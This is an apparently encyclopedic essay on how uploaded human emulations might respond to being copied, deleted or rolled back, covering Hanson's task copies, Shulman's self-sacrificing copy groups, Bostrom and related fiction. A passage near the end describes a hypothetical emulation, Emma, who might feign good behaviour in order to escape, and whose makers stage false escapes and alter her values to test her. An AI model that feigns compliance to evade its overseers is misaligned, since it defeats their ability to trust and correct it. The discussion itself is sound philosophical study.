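# How an Uploaded Human Might Respond to Being Copied, Deleted or Rolled Back

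## What copying, deleting and rolling back an uploaded person would involve

An uploaded human, or emulation, is software that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to think, remember and feel as that person would. Philosophers have mostly asked whether the software would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. A more practical question is how the uploaded person would respond to being treated as software. Whoever controls the computer could start a second copy, stop the program for good, or restore a save from a week earlier, erasing everything the person had experienced since. Because no emulation exists yet, the evidence has to come from partly similar cases, such as forecasts and thought experiments about copies, surveys of what people expect for themselves, and patients who have lost memories.

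### From a brain to a running program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model of a brain an emulation only if it produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A model that only matches the outputs is a simulation. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. So an emulation running from an old save should have a real gap in its memory where the missing days were, as a person would.

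To turn a brain into a program, researchers first record the activity of neurons in the living brain. After death, they preserve the brain with chemicals, remove it, cut it into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph them under an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron and its connections through the stack of images, and people correct its errors. Modellers then adjust a computer model until its neurons behave like the recorded ones, and connect it to a simulated or robotic body.

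Philosophers call uploading by slicing "destructive" because it destroys the brain. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) describes two alternatives. In gradual uploading, tiny devices replace the neurons one at a time while the person stays awake. In non-destructive uploading, a scanner reads the brain and leaves it intact, though Chalmers did not expect such a scanner soon. After destructive uploading, the software person is the only one left, but after non-destructive uploading the biological original is still alive. Chalmers thinks the original would naturally regard himself as the real one and the upload as "at best some sort of branchline copy".

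Once a person runs as software, an operator can save the program's whole state like any other file. *Whole brain emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an early roadmap for the field, listed backup copies among the possible benefits, provided the problems about identity were settled. In *Killed by bad philosophy*, Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, uses evidence from surgery to answer doubts that an inactive file could hold a person. Surgeons have cooled patients until their brain activity stopped, and hundreds of reports describe patients who went on to lead high-functioning lives, so memory and character can survive a complete halt. However, these patients kept the same brain throughout, so the surgery is better evidence that a person can survive being paused than that a person can survive being copied.

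Nobody has emulated a human. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, complete wiring maps at the level of single synapses exist only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, 0.00007% of the whole, and proofreaders have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. No method has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and emulation of mice and humans remains at the proof-of-concept stage. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, described a wiring map of the fly's brain joined to a simple neuron model and a simulated body. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* replied that a video could not establish such a claim, and asked for the data. Andregg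 conceded, in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, that the company could not trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts the first human brain on a computer in the next few decades, but not in the next few years.

### One save and one restoration

In a rollback, an operator stops an emulation, discards its current state and restarts it from an earlier save. For example, if the operator saves an emulation on Monday at 9:00, lets it run until Friday at 17:00 and then rolls it back to Monday's save, the person who comes back has lost four days and eight hours.

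If the operator stops the program on Friday, saves nothing of Friday's state and starts nothing in its place, the person has been deleted, even if Monday's file is still in storage. A rollback is this kind of deletion followed by a restart from Monday's file. If the operator had also saved Friday's state and later resumed from it, the person would only have been paused and would have lost nothing.

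An operator can copy an uploaded person without ending the original. If the operator starts the saved file on a second machine at 9:00 on Monday while the first keeps running, two people with the same past begin to live separate lives, each called a branch. By 17:00 on Friday, each has four days and eight hours of memories that the other lacks. Deleting one of them would destroy those memories, but the other would still remember their shared past. Robin Hanson's task copies do one short job and then end, so each ending destroys only a short stretch of memory.

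The amount of time lost in a rollback matters. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, imagines Shriya, an artificial person with roughly human emotions and cognition. She dies in a parachuting accident and returns a week later from a backup made five months before. To her it feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. A friend fills her in on the main events, and she has to retake her knitting course. She may also find that she promised in July to give lectures in China, a prospect she now dreads. If the backup had been made ten years earlier, a woman of thirty-five would come back as she was at twenty-five. If it dated from when she was five, whoever came back would probably grow into somebody else, and Schwitzgebel suggests that death has then become a matter of degree. The case describes the situation well, but Shriya's reactions are invented, so it isn't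 evidence of how anyone would feel.

### The person before the rollback and the person after it

Two people can react to a rollback, and they know very different things.

The Friday person has lived through the week. If somebody has told her about the restoration, she spends her last hours knowing that at 17:00 it will erase everything since Monday morning, including what she learned, whom she met and what she decided. She can be afraid, argue and try to stop it.

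The restored person wakes believing that it is Monday at 9:00. She doesn't remember the announcement or whatever she felt about it, and learns from a clock or another person that it is Friday evening. How much this upsets her presumably depends on what happened in those four days. Losing a quiet week would matter little to her, but losing a reconciliation with a dying parent would be a heavy loss, even though she could know of it only from others. She remembers anything she agreed to before the save, including any agreement to make saves at all. If the Friday person left a message, the restored person can read it.

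We can learn from amnesia only about the restored person. A patient with retrograde amnesia, who has lost memories from before an injury or illness, also wakes to find time missing and has to learn about it from others. But a head injury comes without warning, so the earlier self had no chance to dread the loss or object to it. A patient's calm about the missing years is therefore no evidence of how the Friday person would face 17:00.

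Even for the restored person, being rolled back is only partly like having amnesia. Amnesia usually comes with brain damage, which can change a patient's mood or insight as well as her memory. A restored emulation would be in exactly the condition she was in when she was saved. She would also know that somebody had decided to restore her, whereas a patient who lost her memory to an infection has no one to blame.

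If an uploaded person is deleted and never restarted, she can react only beforehand. Any later reaction would have to come from her other branches or the people who knew her.

### Sandberg on partial deaths

Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) surveys the moral problems of brain emulation. Discussing the paper in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and because it always stops experience and identity irreversibly. Backups weaken the second reason. He said emulations "can have partial deaths that do not seem as bad", and imagined one that risks its life, dies, and returns without the memories formed since its last backup.

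Sandberg's reasoning makes Friday's ending in the timeline above a partial death, since everything up to Monday at 9:00 carries on. This holds only if the restored person continues the life of the one who ended. Sandberg similarly wrote that the hope of escaping mortality by uploading depends on agreeing that emulations continue one's identity. The emulation he imagined also chose its risk, whereas an operator may order a rollback without asking the uploaded person. Even consent does not settle the matter. Live Science leaves open whether an emulation may volunteer for painful or lethal experiments on the understanding that a backup will replace the suffering copy.

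Sandberg was stricter about endings with no such continuation. Early scans might produce damaged emulations, and BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his view that if it would be wrong to pull the plug on a biological human, it would also be wrong to do so to the matching emulation. He recognized that this would have an awkward result, a growing number of emulated patients who need resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. He raised with Gizmodo the possibility of storing such an emulation indefinitely, which counts here as a pause with no end date.

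All these judgements concern how bad an ending would be and what others would owe the emulation, not how the emulation would feel about it. A person may be terrified of a partial death even if it is much less bad than an ordinary one.

### Whether the restored person is the same person

Before philosophers turned to uploading, a standard case for this question was the simple teletransporter, a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds a molecule-for-molecule duplicate out of new matter. Chalmers distinguishes an optimistic view, on which the traveller survives, from a pessimistic one, on which the traveller dies and a duplicate takes over. He applies to uploading much of what Derek Parfit wrote about teletransportation in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

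Many optimists rely on psychological continuity, the overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character that links a person at one time to a person at another. The traveller's duplicate has the entire chain, up to the last thought before departure. A rollback is worse in this respect, because the restored person continues the Monday person's life without anything the Friday person learned or decided after 9:00 on Monday. The Friday person and the restored person share a past, as two branches do, but one starts when the other stops. The Friday person's position is closer to Parfit's harder case, in which the traveller must die while his replica lives, than to the simple teletransporter.

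Reductionism about personal identity is the view that a person's continued existence consists only in physical and psychological connections, with no further fact about who is who. On this view, someone who knows exactly which memories the rollback keeps and which it destroys has nothing more to learn by asking "but will it be me?" Someone who believes in a further fact can accept all the same details and still fear that she will cease to exist on Friday at 17:00.

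People's reactions may not follow from their theories. Chalmers is most inclined to think that destructive uploading is survival, but says he is unsure enough to hesitate before undergoing it. He also expects that if gradual uploading ever happens, most people will come to accept it as survival, because friends and relatives who have gone through it will behave as before and say that they are still there. A rollback would probably reassure people less, since the friends would notice that the week was gone.

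### Distress, resentment and self-protection

"Would they mind?" runs together reactions that can occur separately.

Distress is suffering at the prospect of an ending or on discovering a loss, and it includes fear, grief and lasting unease. For the Friday person, its most obvious source is fear of death. *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* (Linssen and Lemmens, 2016) treats awareness of death as a central motive of human activity, so overwhelming that people look for ways to cope with it. A faithful emulation of a human mind would presumably start out with the same fear, even if having backups later changed it.

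Resentment is a grievance against whoever ordered the act, usually with a belief that they had no right to order it. A rollback the uploaded person asked for should therefore cause less resentment than one she learned about afterwards.

Self-protective behaviour means refusing, bargaining, hiding or fleeing, and it need not come from fear. The Friday person might calmly refuse the rollback because she wants to keep a piece of work she has finished since Monday, while another person might be terrified and still comply. The restored person can't protect the days she has already lost. She can only bargain over the next rollback, for instance by demanding a save every evening or a veto, and she may well do so out of resentment even if she feels no fear. The rollback at 17:00 erases the Friday person's own resentment, though anyone she told about it may remember.

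## Robin Hanson's work copies that end after one task

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects uploaded people to copy themselves for a few hours' work and then end the copies, and expects the copies to accept this. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016; revised 2018) supposes that brain emulation becomes cheap within about a century, and applies standard economics and social science to the result. Hanson describes this world without recommending it and claims only modest confidence. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander's 2016 *Book Review* quotes his estimate that the analysis will usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if its key assumptions hold. Without assuming that they hold, Hanson estimates at least 10%.

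### An economy of short-lived copies

In Hanson's scenario, a company that needs a thousand programmers finds one excellent programmer and copies her a thousand times. Every other employer can do the same, so wages fall to no more than about four times the cost of running an emulation. Copies of about a thousand original people earn most of the wages, and Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. To pay for their hardware, emulations work perhaps twelve hours of every day they experience, mostly in pleasant virtual offices.

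Most emulations in this world are copies made for one task, which Hanson calls "spurs". An emulation makes one at the start of the working day, and by the end of the day the copy has either ended or retired. A retired copy keeps running at a much slower, cheaper speed. Many of the tasks take about an hour of the copy's own time. Hanson expects a typical emulation to run about a thousand times faster than a human brain, so an eight-hour copy would last 29 seconds by an ordinary clock (author's arithmetic).

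Hanson's TED talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?* includes a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for the last twenty years. Every day he had a thousand copies, each of which did one two-hour plumbing job, and only one of them continued to the next day. He remembers a life of leisure, but he and his copies spent nearly all their combined hours working.

### Why a one-day worker costs less

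Running an emulation costs money even while she sleeps. One who runs around the clock and works twelve hours a day needs two hours of computing for every hour of work, and one who works eight hours needs three (author's arithmetic). A task copy starts rested and ends before she needs to sleep, so nearly all the computing her employer pays for is spent on work. Hanson estimates that this cuts the cost by a factor of two or three.

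Hanson also uses research on tiredness to guess how long the tasks would last. In a passage Alexander quotes, mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by about 1% per minute of rest, so a worker needs roughly a tenth of the day for breaks, with no more than an hour or two between them. A copy who exists for only an hour can skip the breaks. Alexander gives the example of a surgeon who sleeps for one night and is then saved to a file. When the running copy gets tired, she finishes her operation, the employer deletes her, and a fresh copy from the same file takes the next patient. The employer could also give the surgeon one holiday and start every copy from the end of it.

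The employer loses whatever each copy learns. Alexander's surgeon never gets better at surgery, because every copy begins with the same experience. Suppose an hour of work uses one unit of hardware if a task copy does it, and two or three if a worker who goes on living does it. Keeping the worker is then worthwhile only if what she learns in that hour is worth more than the extra one or two units (author's arithmetic). In an interview with Fitch, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson said that people now learn from boring tasks because doing and learning come together, whereas emulations would choose a few things to learn from and do without the rest. Fitch's example is a copy who goes to the motor-vehicle office. At the end she might tell the original what happened, but the original would not have lived through it.

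Plenty of work would not suit copies that end after one task. A commenter on the economics website Econlib suggested switching on an emulated chef to get a recipe and then switching her off. Hanson replied that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers.

Hanson suggests using task copies for counselling, auditing and police searches, so that the private information a copy sees is lost when she ends. He also imagines a "safe" in which a copy of a president explains a state secret to a copy of a citizen. The only information that leaves the safe is one bit, which records whether the citizen's copy found the reasons convincing. Unlike the Friday person in the earlier timeline, who could leave a message for the person restored from Monday's save, the citizen's copy can't leave one, so nobody outside would know if she was terrified at the end.

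### Ending as forgetting

Hanson claims that emulations would see an ended copy as "a part of them they choose not to remember" and would not call its ending death. In a summary for *The New Yorker*, which Hanson quotes in his post *New Yorker on Age of Em*, Joshua Rothman explains that a copy who has finished her job will ask "Do I want to remember this?" rather than "Do I want to die?", since other copies will live on.

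In the talk, Hanson asks the audience to imagine taking a drug at the start of a party that will keep them from remembering it after that day. Late in the evening, a guest could tell herself that she is about to die, because the person who wakes tomorrow won't remember the party. Or she could tell herself that she will go on tomorrow and simply won't remember it. Hanson thinks a task copy could take either attitude. She could hate being a new creature with a short life, or she could see herself as part of a larger creature who won't remember this part. He predicts that copies will take the second attitude, "not because it's philosophically correct, but because it helps them get along."

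So Hanson is forecasting what emulations will believe, and he leaves open whether the belief is true. He doesn't expect them to be calm about everything. In his scenario, most emulations fear the destruction of war, and they fear that somebody will steal a copy of their minds, because a thief could torture or enslave it. They would also resent being slowed down, which he told Fitch they would see as a failure and a loss of status.

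People alive today seem to feel differently. Hanson told Fitch that many people get indignant when he describes a task copy as someone who lasts a short time and is then erased. When he says the copy will retire to a slower speed, much of the objection disappears. This is only Hanson's impression of his audiences, and indignation on behalf of a stranger is different from fear for oneself. But the first uploaded humans would come from a population much like those audiences, so these reactions are some evidence against his prediction.

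### Is it like a forgotten party?

The party comparison works best on the question of blame. The guest remembers taking the drug herself, and the task copy likewise remembers agreeing to be copied. A copy who resents the arrangement will remember ordering it herself.

The party comparison works less well for the ending. Even a guest who will remember nothing can expect to wake up in the same body. At 17:00 the task copy can't expect to wake, because the person who is supposed to carry on for her has been awake all day somewhere else, doing something else. A drug that erased the evening perfectly would be equivalent to a rollback to the start of the party, with a restored person waking afterwards, whereas ending a task copy deletes one branch without restoring anyone.

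Some commenters on Hanson's blog have objected that although real drugs stop a brain from storing memories, the brain that wakes in the morning still developed from the one at the party. To match the copy's case, the drug would have to reset the brain so completely that the evening had no effect on the morning. A reader who doubts that the copy survives will probably also doubt that the guest survives that drug, so the comparison depends on much of what it was meant to show.

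Hanson's prediction concerns what a copy would feel at the end of her shift, and that copy may not be a reductionist about personal identity. A reductionist could answer, perhaps rightly, that if memories and character are what matter, it makes no difference which body or machine carries them on.

### Habit, culture and selection

Hanson also expects acceptance because he thinks new attitudes come less from moral progress than people believe, and more from adapting to new situations. Emulations who make copies every day would have years to adapt.

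They could adapt to only part of this, however. Hanson's plumber has made copies on about 7,300 days, and roughly 7.3 million copies have ended in that time (author's arithmetic). He remembers none of those endings, only days when he finished his job and carried on living. Long practice could make him relaxed about creating copies, but he could learn about ending only from others. Hanson expects emulations to save recordings of their lives, and a plumber who had watched many of his copies finish work cheerfully might be less afraid when his own turn came. Recordings that showed panic would make him more afraid.

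In his argument from culture, Hanson told Fitch that farming societies used conformity and religion to keep people to strict rules, and that those pressures weakened as people became rich enough to ignore them. He argues that emulations on subsistence wages would feel the pressures again. In the talk he adds that poor creatures mostly do what it takes to survive, which is why he thinks their behaviour is predictable.

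This last step is odd when applied to a task copy, because the attitude he predicts helps her clan survive but makes it easier for her to end. It follows from a drive to survive only if she already counts the clan's survival as her own, which is the attitude the argument was supposed to explain. A clan could teach this attitude, and Hanson expects clans to work at making members identify with one another, but teaching takes time. He describes the new society after it has settled down and mostly leaves out the transition. Someone scanned today and switched on tomorrow would, as he says, have been the human original a day earlier, so she would arrive with today's ideas about death.

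Selection is Hanson's strongest argument. Alexander writes that it is almost irrelevant whether going to sleep and not waking is like handing over to another version of oneself, because at least some emulations will think so, they will volunteer for short tasks, and the economy will leave everyone else behind. If one person in a thousand were willing, employers could fill every post with copies of that person. Hanson made an early form of the argument more than twenty years before the book. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) proposed that fast, cheap copying could make Darwinian evolution of human values powerful again, and that most uploads would then value life even when it was hard or short.

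The same argument makes Hanson's forecast less informative about how an ordinary person would react. If employers choose to copy the one person in a thousand who doesn't mind ending after a task, we can't learn from a trillion calm copies how the other 999 people would feel.

Selection also acts mainly on what people do. An employer would stop copying a worker who sabotaged her last hour or spent it crying instead of working. If she finished the job on time and dreaded the end in silence, the employer would lose nothing, and the original, who never felt the dread, would volunteer again the next morning. Selection could also favour people who think of the ending as death and accept it for the sake of the group, as in the copy groups bred for self-sacrifice that Carl Shulman has described. In his 1994 article, Hanson expected selection to produce a strong love of life, which would make a person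 glad to start an eight-hour life but might also make her sorry to finish it.

### The person who agrees and the copy who wakes

At 8:55, an emulated accountant agrees to make a copy of herself for a day's auditing, expecting to have the day free and collect the pay. At 9:00 there are two accountants, and both remember agreeing and expecting a free day. One of them was right, but the other has to be told "You are the copy," as Hanson puts it in his talk.

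The copy was asked and said yes, but she was picturing an evening at home that she won't have. A very clear-headed accountant might have told herself at 8:55 that two people would remember this conversation and that one of them would end at 17:00. It would be hard to keep thinking this way, because the accountant who makes tomorrow's decision will always be one who expected an evening at home and got it. Among the plumber's copies, 999 are wrong to expect this each day for every one who is right.

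One remedy is to ask the copy again after 9:00. A commenter on Hanson's blog pointed out that this would take about ten seconds, and suspected that anyone who refused to ask was afraid of the answer. Another thought that what the copy discovers could itself turn her against the original. Losing two hours of memory is normally minor, he argued, but not if something in those hours changes how a person sees herself. As soon as the copy learns that someone with her own mind is prepared to destroy whatever is new in her, she may well start to want different things from the original.

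If the copy says no, somebody has to pay to keep her running. Alexander gives figures for retiring her at a slow speed: if an emulation costs $100 a year at normal speed, $10 invested at 1% would earn ten cents a year, enough to run her indefinitely at a thousandth of that speed. Eight hours of work at normal speed costs about nine cents, so retiring the copy this way costs about 110 times as much as the job she was made for (author's arithmetic). At a millionth of normal speed, one cent would be enough, adding about 11% to the cost of the job, but she would experience only 32 seconds a year. Hanson expects emulations to resent slow speeds, and he warns that slow retirees would be at risk if the civilization around them collapsed. She might not consider this much better than ending.

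### Eight hours or forty years

Suppose that at 16:55 the accountant's copy isn't sure whether Hanson's description is right. She loses eight hours if the ending is a kind of forgetting, but if it is death she loses the rest of her life, which might be forty years, or 14,610 days. Even if she is 90% confident that it is only forgetting, the 10% chance of death gives her an expected loss of 1,461 days, compared with less than a third of a day from forgetting (author's arithmetic).

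She would have to put the probability of death at about one in 44,000 for that risk to weigh no more than the eight forgotten hours. Few people are that sure of any view about personal identity, as Chalmers's hesitation about uploading suggests.

The calculation can be disputed. At 8:55 the accountant was choosing between making a copy for a day and making no copy, because nobody in Hanson's economy would pay for the forty years. A copy who has eight decent hours loses nothing by being made on those terms. But at 16:55 the copy exists and is comparing stopping with continuing. Her loss would now include the years she would have if someone did pay, just as a poor patient can lose years of life because they can't afford an expensive treatment.

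A reductionist would also reject the 10%, because on that view there is no further fact to be unsure about. The copy could then ask only how much it matters that her branch stops while a very similar one goes on, which is close to the question raised by Parfit's traveller who must die while his replica lives. The calculation also leaves out how she feels, since some people would be frightened by a one-in-ten chance of death and others would finish the audit without thinking about it. But it does show that a copy who was mostly persuaded by Hanson could still reasonably be afraid.

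### Hanson's critics

Alexander admires the book but distrusts Hanson's tendency to assume that competition will lead people to whatever works best. He compares it with predictions made in 1900 by the engineer John Watkins, who expected English to drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient. Alexander counts only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions as even somewhat correct. Hanson makes the same kind of assumption when he claims that copies will adopt the forgetting attitude because it helps them get along. But people don't always adopt attitudes that would help them; many still dread injections, for example.

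Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, attacked the book on other grounds in a post on Econlib. He asked why employers who can choose whom to copy wouldn't choose the most robot-like people they can find, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. If they did, Hanson's comparisons with ordinary human behaviour would mostly fail. Hanson seems to accept much of this. He told Fitch that people became more docile in the farming era, that large organizations now reward those who conform, and that the trend would plausibly continue among emulations. Caplan doesn't discuss the endings of task copies, but docile workers would presumably not resist them, and an observer could learn little from their obedience about whether they were afraid.

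Caplan also asked why the emulations' owners would not use threats of pain or sudden death to make them work. Hanson writes in his book that modern employers rarely use pain, which suggests that it motivates people poorly in advanced jobs. Caplan replied that free workers would quit if an employer hurt them, but slaves can't, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked hard partly because they feared execution. If he is right that threats of death would work on emulations, then emulations would still fear death. Hanson could answer that they might fear the end of their whole clan, or of their main line, without fearing the end of a one-day copy. Threatening to delete a task copy would be nearly useless if she is due to end at 17:00 whatever she does. Her employer would have to threaten her with pain or promise her more time instead.

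Another Econlib commenter, Tom West, proposed avoiding the problem by removing self-awareness and keeping the intellect. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain for self-awareness that could be removed while the rest kept working. The book assumes that emulations are hard to modify beyond a limited set of tweaks, so only upbringing, custom and the choice of whom to copy can soften his workers' fear of death.

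### The opposite prediction in fiction

Fiction writers have been gloomier than Hanson about such copies. Their stories aren't evidence of how anyone would react, but three of them depict the copy's point of view in ways that Hanson doesn't.

In qntm's short story "Lena" (2021), written as an encyclopedia article from the future, a researcher named Miguel Acevedo becomes the first person whose brain scan can run as a program. People all over the world copy the scan and put it to work. It stays popular because it wakes up calm and willing. The story mentions in passing that most later uploads wake up disoriented and then fall into terror and panic. qntm accepts Hanson's argument about selection, since users choose the upload that cooperates, but makes it horrifying.

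The clay copies in David Brin's novel *Kiln People* (2002) last about a day. A copy who gets home in time can pass its memories back to the original, and the book opens with a badly damaged copy of the detective Albert Morris struggling to do so. The copies can put up with short lives because they expect somebody to remember them. Hanson's task copies give up that prospect to save money. Even so, another copy that Morris makes to do the chores decides not to do them and goes off on its own.

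Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994) begins with Paul Durham waking up and realizing that he is the software copy. All the earlier copies of Durham chose to end themselves soon after waking, and every other copy of a young and healthy person in the novel has done the same. They can't stand having woken up as the copy. This copy panics even though he remembers planning the experiment. When he tries to shut himself down, he finds that the original Durham has disabled the exit.

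## Carl Shulman's copy groups selected for self-sacrifice

Hanson expects most emulations to come to see ending a copy as a kind of forgetting. Carl Shulman's forecast would hold even if only a few did. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman, a visiting fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that competition would fill the world with copies of whoever was willing to end, whatever their reasons. He calls the result a superorganism, meaning a group of related emulations who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Each copy still has its own mind. The abstract of his Oxford talk that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, compares such groups to social insects and multicellular life.

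### How competition would favour willing copies

Like Hanson, Shulman starts with cheap copying that drives wages down. In his version, they fall until they only just cover the rent of the hardware. Small differences in productivity then determine which emulations get to run. Suppose an hour of hardware costs $1.00 and most emulations do $1.00 worth of work in it. If a new line of copies does $1.10 worth, its backers can offer $1.05 for the same hour, and the other emulations can no longer afford the hardware.

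Most of the advantages Shulman describes depend on deleting copies freely, "without objections from the individual emulations being deleted". One is the use of task copies, which he thinks could multiply output severalfold on work that takes under an hour, but this is a one-time gain.

Better training could keep raising productivity. An employer could teach a thousand copies of one accountant by a thousand methods, test them all, start the next round from the best one and delete the other 999. If each round made her 2% more productive, her output would double after 35 rounds, and the employer would have deleted 34,965 copies (author's arithmetic). Shulman also imagines altering the software to mimic drugs or neurosurgery. He expects most of these changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, so the experiments would be feasible only if the experimenters could delete the failures and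 reuse their hardware.

Willing copies would also be easier to trust. Every copy started from a saved file begins with the same loyalties, which an operator can study through psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. Normally the copies' values would then diverge as they had different experiences. Members of a superorganism would agree to end after a limited time, before their values could change, and fresh copies from the same file would replace them, in effect rolling the members back on a schedule.

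An emulation who wanted to go on living would disrupt these schemes, and Shulman writes that self-concerned individuals "would prefer to escape". Operators would so make the most copies of willing people, and the unwilling could not pay for hardware. A government could forbid this, but Shulman thinks a country that allowed it might grow so fast that other countries would drop their rules or fall under its influence.

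### Different reasons for agreeing

Willing copies would have different views. Some would agree with Parfit that psychological continuity is what matters, and might accept a one-day rollback as calmly as Hanson's party guest accepts forgetting her evening.

Others could accept deletion even if they believed it would end their existence. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would give her life for her country might do so a hundred million times, provided other copies took up her projects and commitments. Someone who cared only about doing good might accept being replaced by an emulation who would do more good. Shulman expects the best candidates to combine productivity with some mixture of these views and values.

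All these people would behave the same way at 17:00 on Friday, but they could feel very differently. The follower of Parfit has little reason for distress. The soldier thinks she is about to die, and brave soldiers are often frightened. Her consent also depends on the cause. She might die willingly for her country but bitterly resent dying to save an accounting firm money on hardware.

Shulman expects operators to strengthen willingness through training, and notes that even a selfish emulation would have a motive to help. Suppose Alice is about to become two people and cares about both as her future selves. She would want each to care about the other, since otherwise one might ruin the other for a small gain. But after the split, a copy who still cares only about her own future no longer has this reason to give way to the other.

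### Finding the people who are willing

Selection only works if people differ, and Shulman points to a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a teletransported traveller survives, while slightly fewer thought he dies. He acknowledges that the question covered only a person's successor, not a copy living alongside the original. People who believe they would survive may also be unwilling to act on that belief, as Chalmers's hesitation about uploading shows.

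Even if only one person in a thousand is truly willing, a random group of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But it would be hard to tell who that person was. Suppose every willing person passes the screening, along with 5% of the unwilling, who pass because they want the job or haven't properly imagined the ending. In a typical group of 3,000, about 153 people would then pass, of whom three would be truly willing (author's arithmetic).

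An employer who relied on consent given before copying could even end up with a workforce unusually likely to object afterwards. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), one commenter suggested that the easiest people to persuade would be egoists who don't identify with their copies, and so don't care what happens to them. But an egoist's copy would also be an egoist, and would care what happens to herself.

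Shulman's staged tests would catch many of these people. An operator could start a copy, tell her she will end in an hour, watch what she does, and repeat the test with a fresh copy who remembers nothing of it. Nobody can test a living person's attitude to death so directly. The results would still be ambiguous. A copy who suspects a test may stay calm because she doesn't believe she will really end. One who hides her fear well will probably hide it every time, so a thousand calm copies of one person are much weaker evidence than a thousand different people who stay calm.

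Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, discuss a similar hypothetical case. Emma is an emulation made by blending the brains of thousands of volunteers, rather than one uploaded person. Her makers copy her, delete copies and erase her memory whenever she makes a choice they dislike. Because Emma could behave well in the laboratory just to get out, without sharing her makers' aims, they stage false escapes to see what she does when she thinks she is free.

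In addition to using selection, Emma's makers alter her mind until she holds her values "in a way that feels authentic". When they first ask her, she says she would like to leave, and she tries to. After enough alterations, she rarely tries. In a real laboratory, the early refusals would be better evidence than the later obedience of how an ordinary person reacts. Bradley and Saad argue that consent is morally objectionable if deception and brainwashing produced it.

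Looking directly at a copy's software might reveal fear that she was hiding, if anyone knew how to recognize fear there.

### Bostrom on voluntary slavery and casual death

Bostrom, Sandberg's co-author on the emulation roadmap, discusses similar workers in *Superintelligence*, under the heading "Voluntary slavery, casual death". According to the summary in *Superintelligence 18*, he argues that artificial minds might live much like slaves even if nobody legally owned them, and that employers might select minds that liked living this way. Because copies would be cheap to make, employers would often find it convenient to start one and turn it off later, which in a sense kills a person.

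In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from the same chapter, Bostrom warns readers not to project their own feelings onto such a worker. Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their families again, but he thinks that does not settle whether the worker would be unhappy. He thinks the way people feel at work today is only moderately more relevant.

This warning is fair for workers chosen because they like the life. It applies much less to a newly uploaded person whom nobody has selected, so asking how we would feel in her place is a reasonable way to begin.

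### Why an unselected copy might resist

Two years before his paper, Shulman argued in the blog post *"Evicting" Brain Emulations* (2008) that ordinary copies would resist being deleted. He imagines a Google server farm that runs millions of copies of Alice, an emulated programmer. A new programming language replaces the one the Alices know, and copies of Bob, who has learned the new one, can do their work more cheaply. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, and they know that Google will soon evict them. They have no other hardware to run on, so Google will be legally killing them for debt.

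Each Alice has the usual reasons for wanting to live, and she has lost her livelihood through no fault of her own. Her interests conflict with those of the investors, who earn more if a Bob uses the hardware. Shulman expects most of the profit from copying to go to whoever paid for the scans, the training and the machines, so the Alices would have few savings to live on. Most other emulations would expect the same fate soon and might sympathize with them. He concludes that the investors would probably lose their property unless they could secure self-sacrificing obedience, either by coercion or by controlling what emulations want. Shulman made the best-known argument that copies would accept deletion, but he expected unselected copies to fight it.

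Shulman quotes Hanson, who expected projects to choose the first people for scanning based on their sanity and earning power, and thought such people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". Hanson noted that even twins fight. If he was right, the first uploaded humans would be among the least selected for accepting their own deletion.

Google plans to stop all of the Alices. This is worse for them than losing a few days to a rollback, because no later Alice will be running to carry on their lives. An Alice who cared mainly about continuity might give up her place if one other Alice could keep running, but one who cared about herself would want to be the Alice who kept running.

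### Hanson's replies

Hanson replied the next day in *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap*. He denied that his scenario needed abnormally obedient people. To support his argument from culture, he wrote that in poor cultures, people with ordinary personalities have accepted starvation, mass slavery and the killing of old people who could no longer work.

But most of Hanson's examples show people tolerating the deaths of others. When a village accepted the killing of its old people, the old people themselves may not have been calm about it. His remark that cultures have helped people to accept death when "their time has come" is more relevant. Still, people probably find that easier to believe at the end of a long life than at thirty, when the programming language they know has become obsolete.

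Hanson also did not expect acceptance to be automatic. He suggested that lenders might have to promise emulations a slow retirement. They could also choose emulations with no history of revolt, even in simulations, or arrange for other copies of the same person to own the hardware and end obsolete copies. An Alice might trust another Alice to treat her fairly, though she might find it worse to be ended by someone with her own mind than by Google.

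They also disagreed about who can consent. Hanson said that possible people, if they could take part in the bargain, would choose a chance at a short life over no life. Shulman answered that people who don't exist yet can't take part in a bargain.

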